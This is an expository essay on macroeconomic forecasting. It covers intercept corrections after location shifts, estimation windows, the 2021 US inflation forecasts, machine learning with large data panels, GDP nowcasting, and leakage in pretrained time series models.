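When the mean in this example moves to 6, the equation's constant rises from 1 to 3. Without random shocks, the series would go from 2 to 4, then 5, 5.5 and 5.75. Forecasting one period ahead, the old equation gives 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 for those four periods. When the series is at 4 and rising towards 6, the old equation predicts a fall to 3. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) notes that after such a shift, forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction from the data.

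A random walk forecast has no mean to return to, so its errors shrink as the series settles. An intercept correction keeps the old equation but adds its latest error to the next forecast. The corrected forecast is

1 + 0.5yₜ + (yₜ − 1 − 0.5yₜ₋₁) = yₜ + 0.5(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The constant cancels out, so its error no longer matters. The table also includes an AR(1) fitted to the changes in the series, which would have a coefficient of −0.25. The table's last column gives the mean squared error when nothing has shifted.

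| Forecast | Miss, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Calm times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AR(1) in levels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| AR(1) in differences | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| Random walk | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Old AR(1) plus its last error | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

All four methods fail to predict the shift. How fast they recover depends on how the series moves to its new level. If it jumps straight to 6, the random walk forecast is correct from the second period on, while the corrected forecast overshoots to 8 before it settles.

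Faster recovery makes forecasts less accurate in calm times, when the last error is pure noise and adding it to the next forecast doubles the error variance. Clements and Hendry (1996) derive this result for systems of equations in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. The random walk ignores the pull back to the mean, which raises the variance by only a third. In this example, the correction therefore improves forecasts on average only if the old equation is out of date more than a quarter of the time. The random walk improves them if the equation is out of date more than about a twelfth of the time, ignoring the few periods the random walk needs to adjust.

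Other corrections raise the variance less. Adding the average of the last four errors raises it by 25% but takes four periods to remove the bias fully. Adding 30% of the last error raises the variance by only 9%. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tests such partial corrections on the average forecast of a group of forecasters and finds that the best share is close to 30%. The gains are minor over most of the sample but reach 12% from 2022 to mid-2025, even when the share is chosen using only past data.

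### Evidence from Britain

Clements and Hendry tested corrections on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated their models on data up to 1979 and forecast the years from 1980 to early 1993, when a deep recession and new economic policies may have changed how the three were related. A model in which wages and prices return to their long-run relationship overpredicted quarterly wage growth by 0.8 percentage points on average, when actual growth averaged about 2%. Models in differences without this relationship had about half the bias.

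With a correction based on the last four errors, the long-run model beat the system in differences up to ten quarters ahead, judged by the sum of squared errors for all three variables. Unemployment dominates that sum, so the sum overstates the benefit of the correction. With only the wage and price equations corrected, the typical error for prices eight quarters ahead was 6.4%, against 5.2% without the correction and 4.3% for the system in differences. The correction removed nearly all the bias, but the noise it added increased the error by more than removing the bias reduced it.

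Corrections did better in the financial crisis. Castle and colleagues estimated models of British GDP on data up to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. Their vector autoregression also used inflation and interest rates. The differenced version applied the same estimated coefficients to changes in the variables, which removes the constants.

| Method | Average overprediction (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
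|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression plus its last error | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Random walk | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Vector autoregression | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| Vector autoregression, differenced | 0.02 | 1.14 |

The larger model did worse than the autoregression, as this explanation predicts. Its differenced version beat both, so the model's coefficients were still useful, but the level of growth to which the forecasts returned had gone out of date. The random walk avoided the resulting bias but was hardly more accurate than the autoregression, because its forecasts were too high as growth fell and too low as growth recovered.

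This evidence comes from one recession and at most 14 forecasts. For annual unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where Castle and colleagues see no location shift, the correction raised a vector autoregression's error from 0.90 to 1.10 points. They compare such methods to insurance, which costs money in years without a fire. But a forecaster has to decide whether to use one before knowing whether there will be a shift.

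The explanation also risks becoming circular. Clements and Hendry point out that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as the economy, because an equation that already includes a term for the change does not break. If every large failure counts as a location shift, the theory cannot be wrong. It is more informative when it predicts that errors will keep the same sign and that a correction will then help. British GDP fits both predictions, while British prices in the 1980s fit only the first.

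### Why an autoregression is only partly protected

A model with more variables has more averages and relationships that can shift. If an equation predicts growth from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, it depends on the growth rate that normally goes with each gap. When that link changes, the forecasts go wrong, but an autoregression is unaffected unless growth itself also shifts. This fits D'Agostino and colleagues' results for the years after 1985. The extra variable can also help. If the gap moves to a level that normally goes with lower growth and the link holds, the larger model will predict a slowdown that the autoregression misses.

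An autoregression in levels also has a mean, so a shift in that mean can still cause a run of errors. Earlier shifts in the sample offer some protection. If half of a long sample has a mean of 2 and the other half a mean of 6, an AR(1) fitted to the whole sample has a coefficient of about 0.875 instead of the true 0.5, because least squares treats the lasting shift as persistence. Around the new mean, its forecasts are then too low by only 0.25 on average, and its mean squared error is 25% above that of the correct equation.

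An autoregression estimated on data that include shifts therefore behaves almost like a random walk. If the data cover only stable times, it does not behave this way and will adapt to a shift more slowly than an equation in differences. The third explanation supports differenced models and random walks more than it supports autoregressions in levels. It may also partly explain why the autoregression with a unit root pretest did so well in Stock and Watson's large comparison.

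### How much of the past to use

Forecasters can also respond to change by dropping old data, as a rolling window does. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can improve forecasts, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

Suppose a series is a constant plus noise, and the constant shifted ten quarters ago after 90 stable quarters. Estimating the constant from the last ten quarters alone adds 10% of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error. Using all 100 quarters cuts this to 1% but also biases the estimate by 0.9 times the shift. The full sample is better if the shift is smaller than a third of the noise's standard deviation. If the shift is half a standard deviation, using the full sample adds 21% of the noise variance. Keeping two or three of the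 old quarters is then best, but it still adds 9%, only slightly less than the 10% from dropping them all.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the date of the break too. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, with 100 observations and a fairly small break after the 25th, the estimated date averaged 16. The best method in that case was to average forecasts from windows of many lengths, without dating the break. Estimating the date first worked better for large breaks. A method that calculated the ideal number of pre-break observations to keep usually did slightly worse than discarding them all, because it relied on poor estimates of the break. These simulations hold the long-run mean fixed, so they leave out shifts in that mean, which Clements and Hendry consider the most harmful kind of break.

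*Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (Hännikäinen, 2016) studied US forecasts made soon after a break. For inflation after the break of the early 1980s, rolling windows and other methods that favour recent data had errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than an expanding window's. For GDP growth from late 2008 to early 2011, the expanding window also did well, but the differences were modest.

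This seems to conflict with the DSGE comparison, where a rolling window greatly improved the autoregression's long-range inflation forecasts. Timing could explain the difference, because a rolling window helps little until most of the data from before the break has dropped out of it. Ten quarters after a break, a 40-quarter window still contains 30 old quarters, so the forecaster has discarded data but is still relying mostly on outdated quarters. By the late 1990s, a 20-year window had dropped most of the 1970s.

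### The inflation forecasts of 2021

None of these methods helps if the shift comes after the forecast. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) studies such a case. US consumer price inflation, measured as the average of annualised monthly rates, was 6.93% in 2021. Early that year the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted 2.48%, the Congressional Budget Office 1.9% and the Federal Reserve's policymakers 2.4%, although they used somewhat different definitions of inflation. Even when averaged with the forecasts they made later in the year, after seeing more of the outcome, their predictions were only 3.89%, 2.65% and 3.83% respectively.

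His benchmark is an ARMA(1,1), which is an AR(1) with one moving-average term. He estimated it on monthly data from 1960 to 2020, as published in January 2021, and forecast all twelve months of 2021 without updating. The average forecast was 3.52%. An AR(4) gave 3.46%, so the moving-average term made little difference.

He then tried four ways of borrowing from the 1970s:

- He re-estimated the same equation on data from 1973 to 1980 only.
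- He took the errors that the equation would have made from February 1978 to January 1979, using earlier data, and added them month by month to the 2021 forecasts.
- He did the same with average errors from 96 starting dates between 1973 and 1980.
- He used the whole sample but gave more weight to months when oil prices were rising about as fast as in December 2020.

The second and third are unusual intercept corrections. *postshock* (2026) explains that a typical correction uses a recent error in the series itself, whereas other methods borrow the effect of a shock from elsewhere. In December 2020 the shift had not happened yet, so the equation's latest error could not reflect it.

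In the table, the last column is the root mean squared error of the twelve monthly forecasts.

| Forecast made with data to December 2020 | Average for 2021 (%) | Monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA, full sample | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Markov-switching autoregression | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| AR(4) with drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| Average of five machine learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| ARMA, 1973–80 only | 6.19 | 2.4 |
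| ARMA plus errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| ARMA plus average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| ARMA weighted by oil prices | 7.82 | 2.4 |

The correction from 1978–79 came within 0.1 points of the annual average, but this was partly luck. It was too high by almost 5 points in August and too low by almost 7 in October. Re-estimating on data from the 1970s made the average less accurate but the monthly forecasts better.

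The estimated coefficients show why the re-estimated equation did better. In the full sample, the constant is 0.49 and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.86, which implies that inflation returns to a mean of about 3.5%. For 1973 to 1980, they are 0.83 and 0.90, which implies a mean of about 8.3%. The two sets of estimates differ mainly in this mean, as Clements and Hendry's account would suggest.

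The model with drifting coefficients did worst because Stevanović let the coefficients change from January 2020, and they adjusted to the low inflation early in the pandemic just before prices rose sharply. Fast adaptation is a disadvantage when a temporary shock comes right before a lasting one. But once inflation had risen, adapting slowly was no better. Even when he re-estimated the ordinary ARMA every month with new data, its forecasts never went much above 5% up to September 2021.

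Stevanović concludes that the models failed mainly because of the composition of the sample, not their functional form. His evidence is that an unchanged linear equation did well on the right decade, while more flexible models did badly on the full sample. This is persuasive for the models he tried, but sample composition and functional form are harder to separate than he suggests. The full sample already included the 1970s, and his oil-weighted estimate in effect makes the equation's coefficients depend on the growth of oil prices, which is a nonlinear model by the usual definition. One could equally conclude that the flexible models had the wrong kind of nonlinearity.

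### Hindsight and the choice of the 1970s

Anyone who knows what happened in 2021 can find a past decade that resembles it. Stevanović addresses this by varying the dates of the estimation window, and 34 of the 56 windows gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But all 56 start between 1970 and 1977 and end between 1978 and 1984, so this tests only the choice of years within a period that was already chosen. The forecasts also depend on the software, since the same 1973–80 window gives 6.19% in one program and 7.69% in another.

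The intercept correction depends much more on the dates. Errors from starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 give inflation forecasts of 6% to 8% for 2021. Those from 1974 and 1975 give forecasts of negative inflation, because a recession followed the first oil shock. He says he chose 1978 because it resembled conditions in early 2021, but a forecaster in December 2020 had not yet seen those conditions.

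He replies that the signals were already there in December 2020. Supply chains were under heavy strain, oil prices were recovering about as fast as they had risen early in the 1973 embargo, and monetary and fiscal policy were very loose. He adds that no other post-war episode combined a supply shock with lasting inflation. He also says he used the 1970s comparison in May 2021, when inflation had begun to rise but most forecasters expected it to fade. That is evidence of foresight, but it came five months after the forecasts in the table.

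The supply chain signal is weaker than he presents it. He puts the Global Supply Chain Pressure Index at 4.0 standard deviations above its mean by December 2020, but nobody could have consulted the index then, because the New York Fed (2022) introduced it in January 2022. His figure also looks too high, since the first published readings, which came after a long rise, were 4.43 for October 2021 and 4.37 for November (FreightWaves, 2022). He is right about the direction, however. According to the Turkish Ministry of Trade's *Global Supply Chain Pressures Remain High But May Have Begun To Moderate* (2022), the index rose dramatically in the winter of 2020, and the shipping costs and business surveys behind it were available to forecasters.

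Household surveys give his argument some support. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, and those under 40 expected 3.0%. The gap had been around half a point before 2020 and reached nearly two points by the middle of 2021. He also had Claude and ChatGPT forecast as economists with different careers. Given data up to the start of 2021, the persona who remembered the 1970s predicted 3.87% and the younger one 2.42%. Both models had been trained on text about 2021, so the difference between the personas is informative only if that knowledge affected both equally. He acknowledges that a prompt mentioning the oil embargo could easily lead the models to draw on later articles comparing 2021 with the 1970s.

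The oil-weighted estimate should be the best defence against hindsight, because the data determine the comparison. It works for headline consumer prices. For consumer prices without food and energy, however, it predicts 2.21%, almost the same as the ordinary ARMA's 2.18%, when the outcome was 5.34%. Stevanović reports that either the 1973–80 estimate or the oil-weighted one always came closest across eight further price indices, but in his figures this is true of only seven. The 1978–79 correction was closest for the other. The eight indices largely reflect the same surge, so they are not eight independent tests.

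He tests this on one other episode. Using errors from 1973 to correct a forecast for 1979 raises it from 8.00% to 12.92%, against an outcome of 12.45%. Re-estimating on 1973–75 gives only 9.08%, and the oil-weighted version gives 7.71%, which is worse than no adjustment. Inflation is known to have surged in 1979 too, so a fuller test would include false alarms, such as the end of 2009, when oil prices had risen sharply and monetary policy was very loose but inflation stayed low.

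The correction that averages over all 96 starting dates is the most reasonable measure of what the comparison could have achieved in December 2020, because it does not depend on picking 1978 over 1974. Its forecast of 5.00% closes a little over two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary ARMA forecast and the outcome. To use it, a forecaster would still have had to choose the 1970s as the period for comparison.

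## The opposing view: machine learning with many predictors does better

The autoregression may also have done well because it was compared with weak models. Most of the nonlinear models in the comparisons up to 2016 used only the past values of the series they were forecasting. On the opposing view, this left unused the main strength of flexible methods, their ability to find the useful variables in a large panel and estimate how they combine.

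Suppose growth is 2 points lower next month whenever credit is tight and house prices are falling, but neither condition matters on its own. Each condition holds at random in half of all months. A linear equation with both variables explains two-thirds of the resulting variation in growth, because growth is lower on average when either condition holds. A regression tree with both variables can explain all of it. A neural network that has only past growth explains none, however flexible it is, because past growth doesn't help predict this month's conditions. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from adding the two variables, and a nonlinear model can add the rest only if it includes them.

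Two studies of US inflation seem to fit this view. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (Nason and Palasciano, 2025) cites Almosova and Andresen's finding that nonlinear methods using only past inflation did not significantly improve on autoregressions. Marcelo Medeiros and co-authors applied machine learning methods to the FRED-MD panel and beat the standard benchmarks, and random forests did especially well. But the two studies differ in their methods as well as their data, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

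### How a panel becomes a forecast

The linear way to use a panel is the factor model from the earlier comparisons, also called a factor-augmented autoregression:

yₜ₊ₕ = c + ρ₀yₜ + ρ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + β₀Fₜ + β₁Fₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ₊ₕ

To calculate the panel's common factors, F, the forecaster puts every series on the same scale and applies principal component analysis. The first factor is the weighted sum of the series that accounts for the most variance in the panel. The second accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on.

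Factors work well when many series share the same underlying movements. Suppose there are 100 series, and half the variance of each comes from a common component and half from its own independent noise. In the average of all 100, the noise mostly cancels and the common component makes up 99% of the variance. A forecaster who uses this average as the predictor has to estimate one coefficient instead of 100.

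Replacing the individual series with a few factors largely solves the problem of short samples. With 240 months of data, a regression on 134 series would have more than half as many coefficients as observations. An equation with an intercept, four lags of the target and two lags of each of three factors has only 11 coefficients, and estimating them adds about 4.6% to the expected squared error. But factors discard information peculiar to a single series, which forecasters sometimes need. Building permits, for example, help predict housing starts more than their contribution to a general factor would suggest.

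A random forest can use the panel itself or factors extracted from it. To forecast h months ahead, the forecaster pairs each past month's predictors with the outcome h months later and grows the trees on these pairs. Each split can use only a random selection of the predictors. Otherwise, most trees would split on the same few strong predictors, and averaging their forecasts could not remove the errors they shared.

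Since each tree predicts a group average, the final forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes. If the current month falls into a group with 10 past months in one tree and a group with 5 in another, each past month in the first group has a weight of 10% and each in the second has a weight of 20%. A past month in both groups has an average weight of 15% across the two trees. The forest therefore gives the most weight to the past months that most resemble the current one, judged by the predictors that best separated high outcomes from low.

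### Separating information from nonlinearity

When a random forest with a large panel of predictors beats an autoregression, the gain may come from the panel, the forest's nonlinearity or how the forecaster tuned it. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, by Philippe Goulet Coulombe, Maxime Leroux, Dalibor Stevanović and Stéphane Surprenant, describes an experiment that varies these features separately.

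They start with two linear models, an autoregression and a factor-augmented autoregression, and modify both in the same ways to make 46 models in all. They use 134 monthly US series from 1960 to 2017 to forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They forecast 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead and test the forecasts over 1980 to 2017. For every variable except the interest rate gap, the target is the average change over the whole horizon.

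For nonlinearity, they use random forests of 500 trees and a method called kernel ridge regression. The latter measures how similar the present is to each past month:

similarity = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two months' predictors and σ controls how quickly similarity fades. If σ is 1, two identical months have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 1 it falls to 0.61, at 2 to 0.14 and at 3 to 0.01. The forecast is a weighted sum of these similarities. A ridge penalty keeps the resulting curve smooth.

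They measure accuracy by dividing each squared error by the target's variance and subtracting the result from 1. Averaged over time, this is the share of the variance that the forecasts explain. They then compare models that differ in only one feature, for the same variable, horizon and date. An effect of 5 points means that adding the feature raised the share explained by five percentage points on average.

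| Feature | Versions compared | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Own past; own past plus the panel | Positive, and larger at longer horizons |
| Functional form | Linear; kernel ridge or random forest | Positive, and larger at longer horizons |
| Regularisation | A few factors; ridge, LASSO or a mixture of the two | No average gain over factors |
| Tuning | BIC; AIC or two kinds of cross-validation | Small differences |
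| Loss function | Squared errors; a loss that ignores small errors | Usually negative |

Regularisation here means any way of limiting a model's flexibility to avoid fitting noise. On average, using a few factors did at least as well as the newer methods, while selecting a small number of predictors reduced the share explained by up to 20 points. This suggests the useful information is spread across many series. But for industrial production one and three months ahead, the most accurate models kept all the principal components and applied a ridge or LASSO penalty.

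Cross-validation chooses settings, such as the size of a penalty, by testing them on data left out of the estimation. The standard version, which splits the sample into five parts and leaves out each in turn, did about as well as the BIC in linear models. Leaving out only the most recent 25% of the sample lowered the share explained by about 1.4 points relative to the BIC. Tuning therefore accounts for little of machine learning's advantage.

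The last row of the table covers support vector regression, which ignores errors below a certain size and penalises larger ones in proportion to how far they exceed it. The method sometimes forecast well, but the comparison with kernel ridge regression suggests that this was due to its nonlinearity rather than its loss function.

### What nonlinearity and the panel each added

Nonlinearity improved accuracy for most combinations of variable and horizon, by up to 23 points. In average economic conditions, its effect at 9, 12 and 24 months was 9.0 points across all models and 13.5 points for models that used the panel of many variables. Half the models used only the series' own past, so the effect for them must have been about 4.5 points, or about a third of the effect for models with the panel.

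The average effect across all five horizons was only 5.8 points, which implies about 1 point at one and three months. If a linear model explains 10% of the variance, an extra point reduces the typical error by about 0.6%. An extra 4.5 points reduces it by 2.5%, 13.5 points by 8%, and the maximum of 23 points by 14%. Forecasters would gain little from nonlinearity on average when looking one quarter ahead, but could gain a useful amount when looking a year or two ahead.

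The panel's effect also grew with the forecast horizon, most of all for inflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues observe that the panel's effects look like those of nonlinearity but vary less and tend towards larger gains. They treat the two as related because a nonlinear model in effect creates extra predictors from the ones it already has. They advise extracting factors from a panel and then putting them into a nonlinear model.

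For industrial production two years ahead, a random forest using factors had an error 11% lower than that of an autoregression. For inflation at the same horizon, a nonlinear support vector regression with factors reduced the error by more than 20%. For unemployment nine months ahead, the nonlinear support vector regression reduced it by 13%, but the linear version reduced it by 17%. These are selected successes from a large number of models, so they overstate what a forecaster choosing one model in advance should expect. The average effects are less affected by this selection.

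The results contradict the simplest form of the opposing view, that nonlinear models lost only because they lacked information. Using only each series' own past, kernel ridge regression improved on linear forecasts for all five variables. It was the most accurate of the 46 models for inflation at 3, 9 and 12 months, and for industrial production at 12 months. The neural networks in Marcellino's comparison had the same kind of information and mostly lost.

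Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the success of modern methods to better control of overfitting. This is plausible for kernel ridge regression, whose penalty limits how closely it can follow the data. It is less convincing for random forests, which they describe as "arguably completely immune" to overfitting. When given only a series' own past values, forests improved forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened those of unemployment, housing starts and the interest rate gap. A forest that does not overfit in the usual sense may still approximate a simple relationship badly.

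In the February 2019 draft of *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, nonlinearity made forecasts of inflation and housing starts worse, but in the later version it generally improves both. The draft has a formula for targets that need differencing twice, while the later version forecasts inflation directly because that gave smaller errors. If the draft applied the formula to consumer prices, the change of target could explain the reversal for inflation. The inflation result would then depend on how the target is defined as well as on the algorithm.

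### When a location shift looks like nonlinearity

A nonlinear model can also forecast better than a linear one because the economy's averages have changed, even if the economy is linear before and after the change. The earlier series, for example, has a mean of 2 in the first half of the sample and 6 in the second, with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 throughout. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict it 12 periods ahead.

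A direct linear equation with one lag has a coefficient of about 0.75 on the latest value. From a value of 6, it predicts 5.5, which is closer to the overall mean of 4. A nonlinear model can fit a curve that stays near 2 when the latest value is near 2 and near 6 when it is near 6. The best such curve has a typical error 11% smaller than the line's. Adding lags to the linear equation would narrow this gap, since the average of several values estimates the current mean more precisely than one value.

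Something similar may have happened with inflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues estimated every model on an expanding window starting in 1960, so the high inflation of the 1970s stayed in the sample. In the 1990s, a method based on similarity would have given most weight to other months of low inflation, whereas a linear equation would have used all months to estimate one mean. This difference would produce gains that are larger at long horizons and do not require a panel, as in the inflation results. It cannot easily explain why nonlinearity helped more with the panel, unless the extra variables also helped identify which period the present resembled.

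A comparison with rolling windows could help separate the two explanations, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left that question for other work. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but it does matter for what we can learn about the economy from the forecasts, because a model that matches the present to similar past periods needs such a period in its sample.

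### Comparisons outside the United States

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated their experiment on a large Canadian panel. The results were broadly similar to those for the US, but the gains from nonlinear models were smaller.

For Britain, Nason and Palasciano show that a panel can improve inflation forecasts without any nonlinearity. Their data consist of 114 monthly series from 1988 onwards, which are the overall consumer price index and the prices of its components, such as transport and food. They express each as a percentage change from a year earlier. Their model extends the autoregression by linking each series to a few others, which they call its neighbours:

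CPIₜ = α₁CPIₜ₋₁ + β₁Nₜ₋₁ + α₂CPIₜ₋₂ + β₂Nₜ₋₂ + … + uₜ

where N is the average of the neighbours. In this form, each extra lag adds just two coefficients, however many neighbours there are.

Choosing the neighbours is difficult because 114 series allow 2⁶⁴⁴¹ possible networks, so Nason and Palasciano generate a set of networks at random. In one setting, any two series have a 3% chance of a link, which gives overall inflation between three and four neighbours on average. Each month they select the networks that have performed best, and their most reliable forecasts average those from several of these networks. Networks with many links forecast badly, because the average of many components is almost the same as overall inflation and so adds little new information.

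This method beat the univariate benchmarks at horizons up to a year, particularly the longer ones. Four to six months ahead, it was also more accurate than the Bank of England's published forecasts, which draw on at least forty models and the judgement of its policy committee. Nonlinearity cannot explain the gain, because the equation is linear. Extra information may not explain all of it either, because the method reselects its networks every month and so, unlike an equation with fixed predictors, can adapt when the components that lead inflation change.

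Other British evidence is less favourable to machine learning. Nason and Palasciano cite a 2024 study by Andreas Joseph and co-authors, who used the prices of individual items to forecast UK inflation with machine learning and shrinkage methods. Only the shrinkage methods significantly beat the benchmarks, and only in some periods. Together, the British studies suggest that detailed price data can help, but a linear equation with some control on its size may be enough to use them.

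*AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, 2026) favours forests. It uses a quantile regression forest, which keeps all the past outcomes in each group instead of only their average, so the weights described earlier give a whole distribution. For example, if past months in which inflation later exceeded 4% have a combined weight of 20%, the forecast gives a 20% chance of inflation above 4%. Blaha combines different points of this distribution into a single forecast, with weights that change over time.

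The forecasts improved on conventional linear benchmarks. They also improved on the mean and median of the forest's own distribution, the usual ways to turn it into one number, so some of the improvement came from the changing weights rather than the forest itself.

### Why the current quarter is easier

Machine learning may have a clearer advantage in estimating what is happening now. Statistical offices publish GDP with a delay, so a central bank has to estimate growth in a quarter that is under way or already over, which economists call nowcasting. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* explains that policymakers feed these estimates into their longer-term forecasting models, so an error about the present can carry over into next year's forecast.

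Nowcasting differs from forecasting a year ahead because much of what a nowcast estimates has already happened. A quarter's GDP is the total of what the economy produced in those three months, so data on electricity use or lorry traffic in the first month already reflect part of it.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose monthly output follows a random walk, so its monthly changes are unpredictable, and that the forecaster has a perfect monthly measure of output. Quarterly growth compares the average of three months with the average of the previous three. It therefore depends on five monthly changes, g₁ to g₅, of which the first two occur in the previous quarter:

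quarterly growth = (g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 2g₄ + g₅)/3

The change in the first month of the quarter, g₃, has the largest weight because it affects the level of output in all three months. If each monthly change has a variance of 1, the variance of quarterly growth is (1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1)/9 = 19/9. The table shows how much of this variance the forecaster can explain as data arrive.

| Information available | Share of variance explained | Typical error relative to always predicting the mean |
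|---|---|---|
| Growth in the previous quarter only, using an AR(1) | 4% | 0.98 |
| All months of the previous quarter | 26% | 0.86 |
| First month of the current quarter as well | 74% | 0.51 |
| First two months of the current quarter | 95% | 0.23 |

The quarterly autoregression explains very little, but adding up the monthly figures is enough to beat it, without a nonlinear model. For growth four quarters ahead, all four rows would be 0%, because none of the relevant monthly changes have happened yet. Real indicators measure output imperfectly, so the actual gains from timely data are smaller, but they fade with the horizon for the same reason.

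The Czech National Bank has used machine learning to forecast GDP since 2023. Its governor described the results in a lecture at Kyoto University (Czech National Bank, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*). According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the average error for quarterly GDP was 0.22 percentage points for a single random forest and 0.21 for the bank's economists. The forest averages the forecasts of 1,000 decision trees and uses dozens of indicators that are available before the official GDP figures, including weekly electricity consumption and truck traffic.

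The bank ran the comparison in real time, which is an important strength because nobody could adjust the model after seeing the outcomes. Both sides used the same data and made their forecasts on the same day. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, whereas the forest ran without human intervention. Matching their accuracy at lower cost would be useful even if the forest never became more accurate than they were.

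The sample is small, however, with at most 15 quarters between the start of 2023 and the lecture's publication in November 2026. If one of 15 forecasts had been 0.15 points closer to the outcome, the two averages would have been equal. The economists could probably also see the forest's forecast, if "all the bank's models" included it, so the two sets of errors may not be independent. The governor expects the machine to become better than the economists soon, but the difference so far is too small to support a prediction either way.

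The reported comparison also includes neither an autoregression nor a linear model with the same weekly data. The linear model would be the more informative comparison, because an autoregression in quarterly GDP uses no information from after the last published quarter. *GDP nowcasting for the euro area and member countries* (2025) suggests that such a model could do well. It evaluated real-time estimates for the euro area and six of its members from 2021 to 2024, and singled out penalised regressions and averages of several models as effective. Penalised regressions are linear, so in that test forecasters could make good use of timely data without a forest.

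## Forecasts from pretrained time series models and language models

Forecasters fit autoregressions, factor models and random forests to the series or panel they want to forecast. A pretrained time series model, also called a time series foundation model, is a neural network that its developers have already trained on a very large number of real or simulated series. Forecasters then apply it to a new series without changing its coefficients.

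The argument for pretraining is that many time series share patterns such as trends, cycles and sudden shifts. A network that has learned these patterns from millions of series does not have to relearn them from a few hundred months of inflation data. If short samples are the main reason richer models lose to autoregressions, pretraining should help a lot. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) proposes simulating data from an estimated DSGE model to get enough of it, then training the network on both the simulations and the historical record.

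### Forecasting without estimation

An autoregression uses the history of a series twice, first to estimate the coefficients and then to calculate the forecast. As *BISTRO* (2026) explains, a pretrained model goes from the history to the forecast in one step, because its coefficients are already fixed. Developers train the model by hiding the last part of a series, having the network predict that part, and adjusting the coefficients to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times with different series. Guerron (2026), in *Chronos-2*, contrasts pretraining with the older approaches of fitting a separate model to each series or one model to a group of related series.

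Training a network on many series can improve its forecasts of a new one. Suppose each series is a constant plus noise with a variance of 1, and the constants vary across series around 2, with a variance of 0.25. With ten observations of a new series, using their average as the forecast adds 10% of the noise variance to the expected squared error. The best forecast puts a weight of 71% on that average and 29% on 2, which adds only 7%. A network trained on enough of these series will come close to this rule without being programmed to use it.

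This is shrinkage again, but toward a target learned from other series, and it has the same limits. With 100 observations instead of ten, both methods add about 1%, so there is almost nothing to gain. If the new series has a constant of 6, unlike the training series, the forecast will be too low by 1.1 on average.

Most pretrained models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Many of them first cut the series into short stretches called patches. The network then calculates a score s for how relevant each earlier patch is to the present one, and converts the scores into weights:

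weight on patch j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. These weights depend on the data, whereas an autoregression gives last month's value the same weight at every date. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) likens this weighting to kernel regression, which also gives more weight to the parts of the past that most resemble the present.

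### Two forms of leakage

To test an autoregression on 2009, a researcher estimates it on data up to 2008. Doing the same with a large pretrained model would mean retraining it for every forecast date, which is too expensive for most researchers. They usually give the finished model the data up to 2008 and ask for a forecast, but its training data may already include 2009.

This first form of leakage is common. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) tests five pretrained models, and the listed training data for three of them includes many of the US series in the test. One of those three, Salesforce's Moirai, was the most accurate of the five. Removing those series would not fully solve the problem, because a network trained on Canadian and European data from 2009 has still learned what happened to industrial economies that year.

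The second form comes from revisions, which change the first estimate of annualized GDP growth by more than one percentage point on average. A model trained on the final figures has learned from information that nobody had at the time.

Training on revised data can also make a model's real-time forecasts worse. Suppose next quarter's growth depends on this quarter's true growth with a coefficient of 0.5. True growth has a variance of 1, and the first estimate adds measurement error with a variance of 0.5. The best coefficient on the first estimate is then 0.5 × 1/1.5 ≈ 0.33, because a third of the estimate's variance is noise. A model trained on revised data would apply 0.5 and give first estimates too much weight. Such training therefore makes a model look better in a test that also uses revised data, but can make it less accurate in a test on the data available at each forecast date.

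### How MACROCAST avoids leakage

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, released in June 2026, to be small enough to retrain every month. It has about one million coefficients, against roughly 10 million for the small version of Moirai 2 and 120 million for Amazon's Chronos-2. Instead of comparing patches, it reads the data one month at a time and keeps a running summary H of what it has read:

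Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ

where xₜ is the latest data. The real H is a large array, but a single number is enough to show the idea. If A were always 0.9 and B always 0.1, H would be a weighted average of past values, as in exponential smoothing. After a long period at 2, a value of 6 would raise it to 2.4. But A and B depend on the latest data, so the network could learn to use 0.5 and 0.5 after such a large jump, which would raise H to 4.

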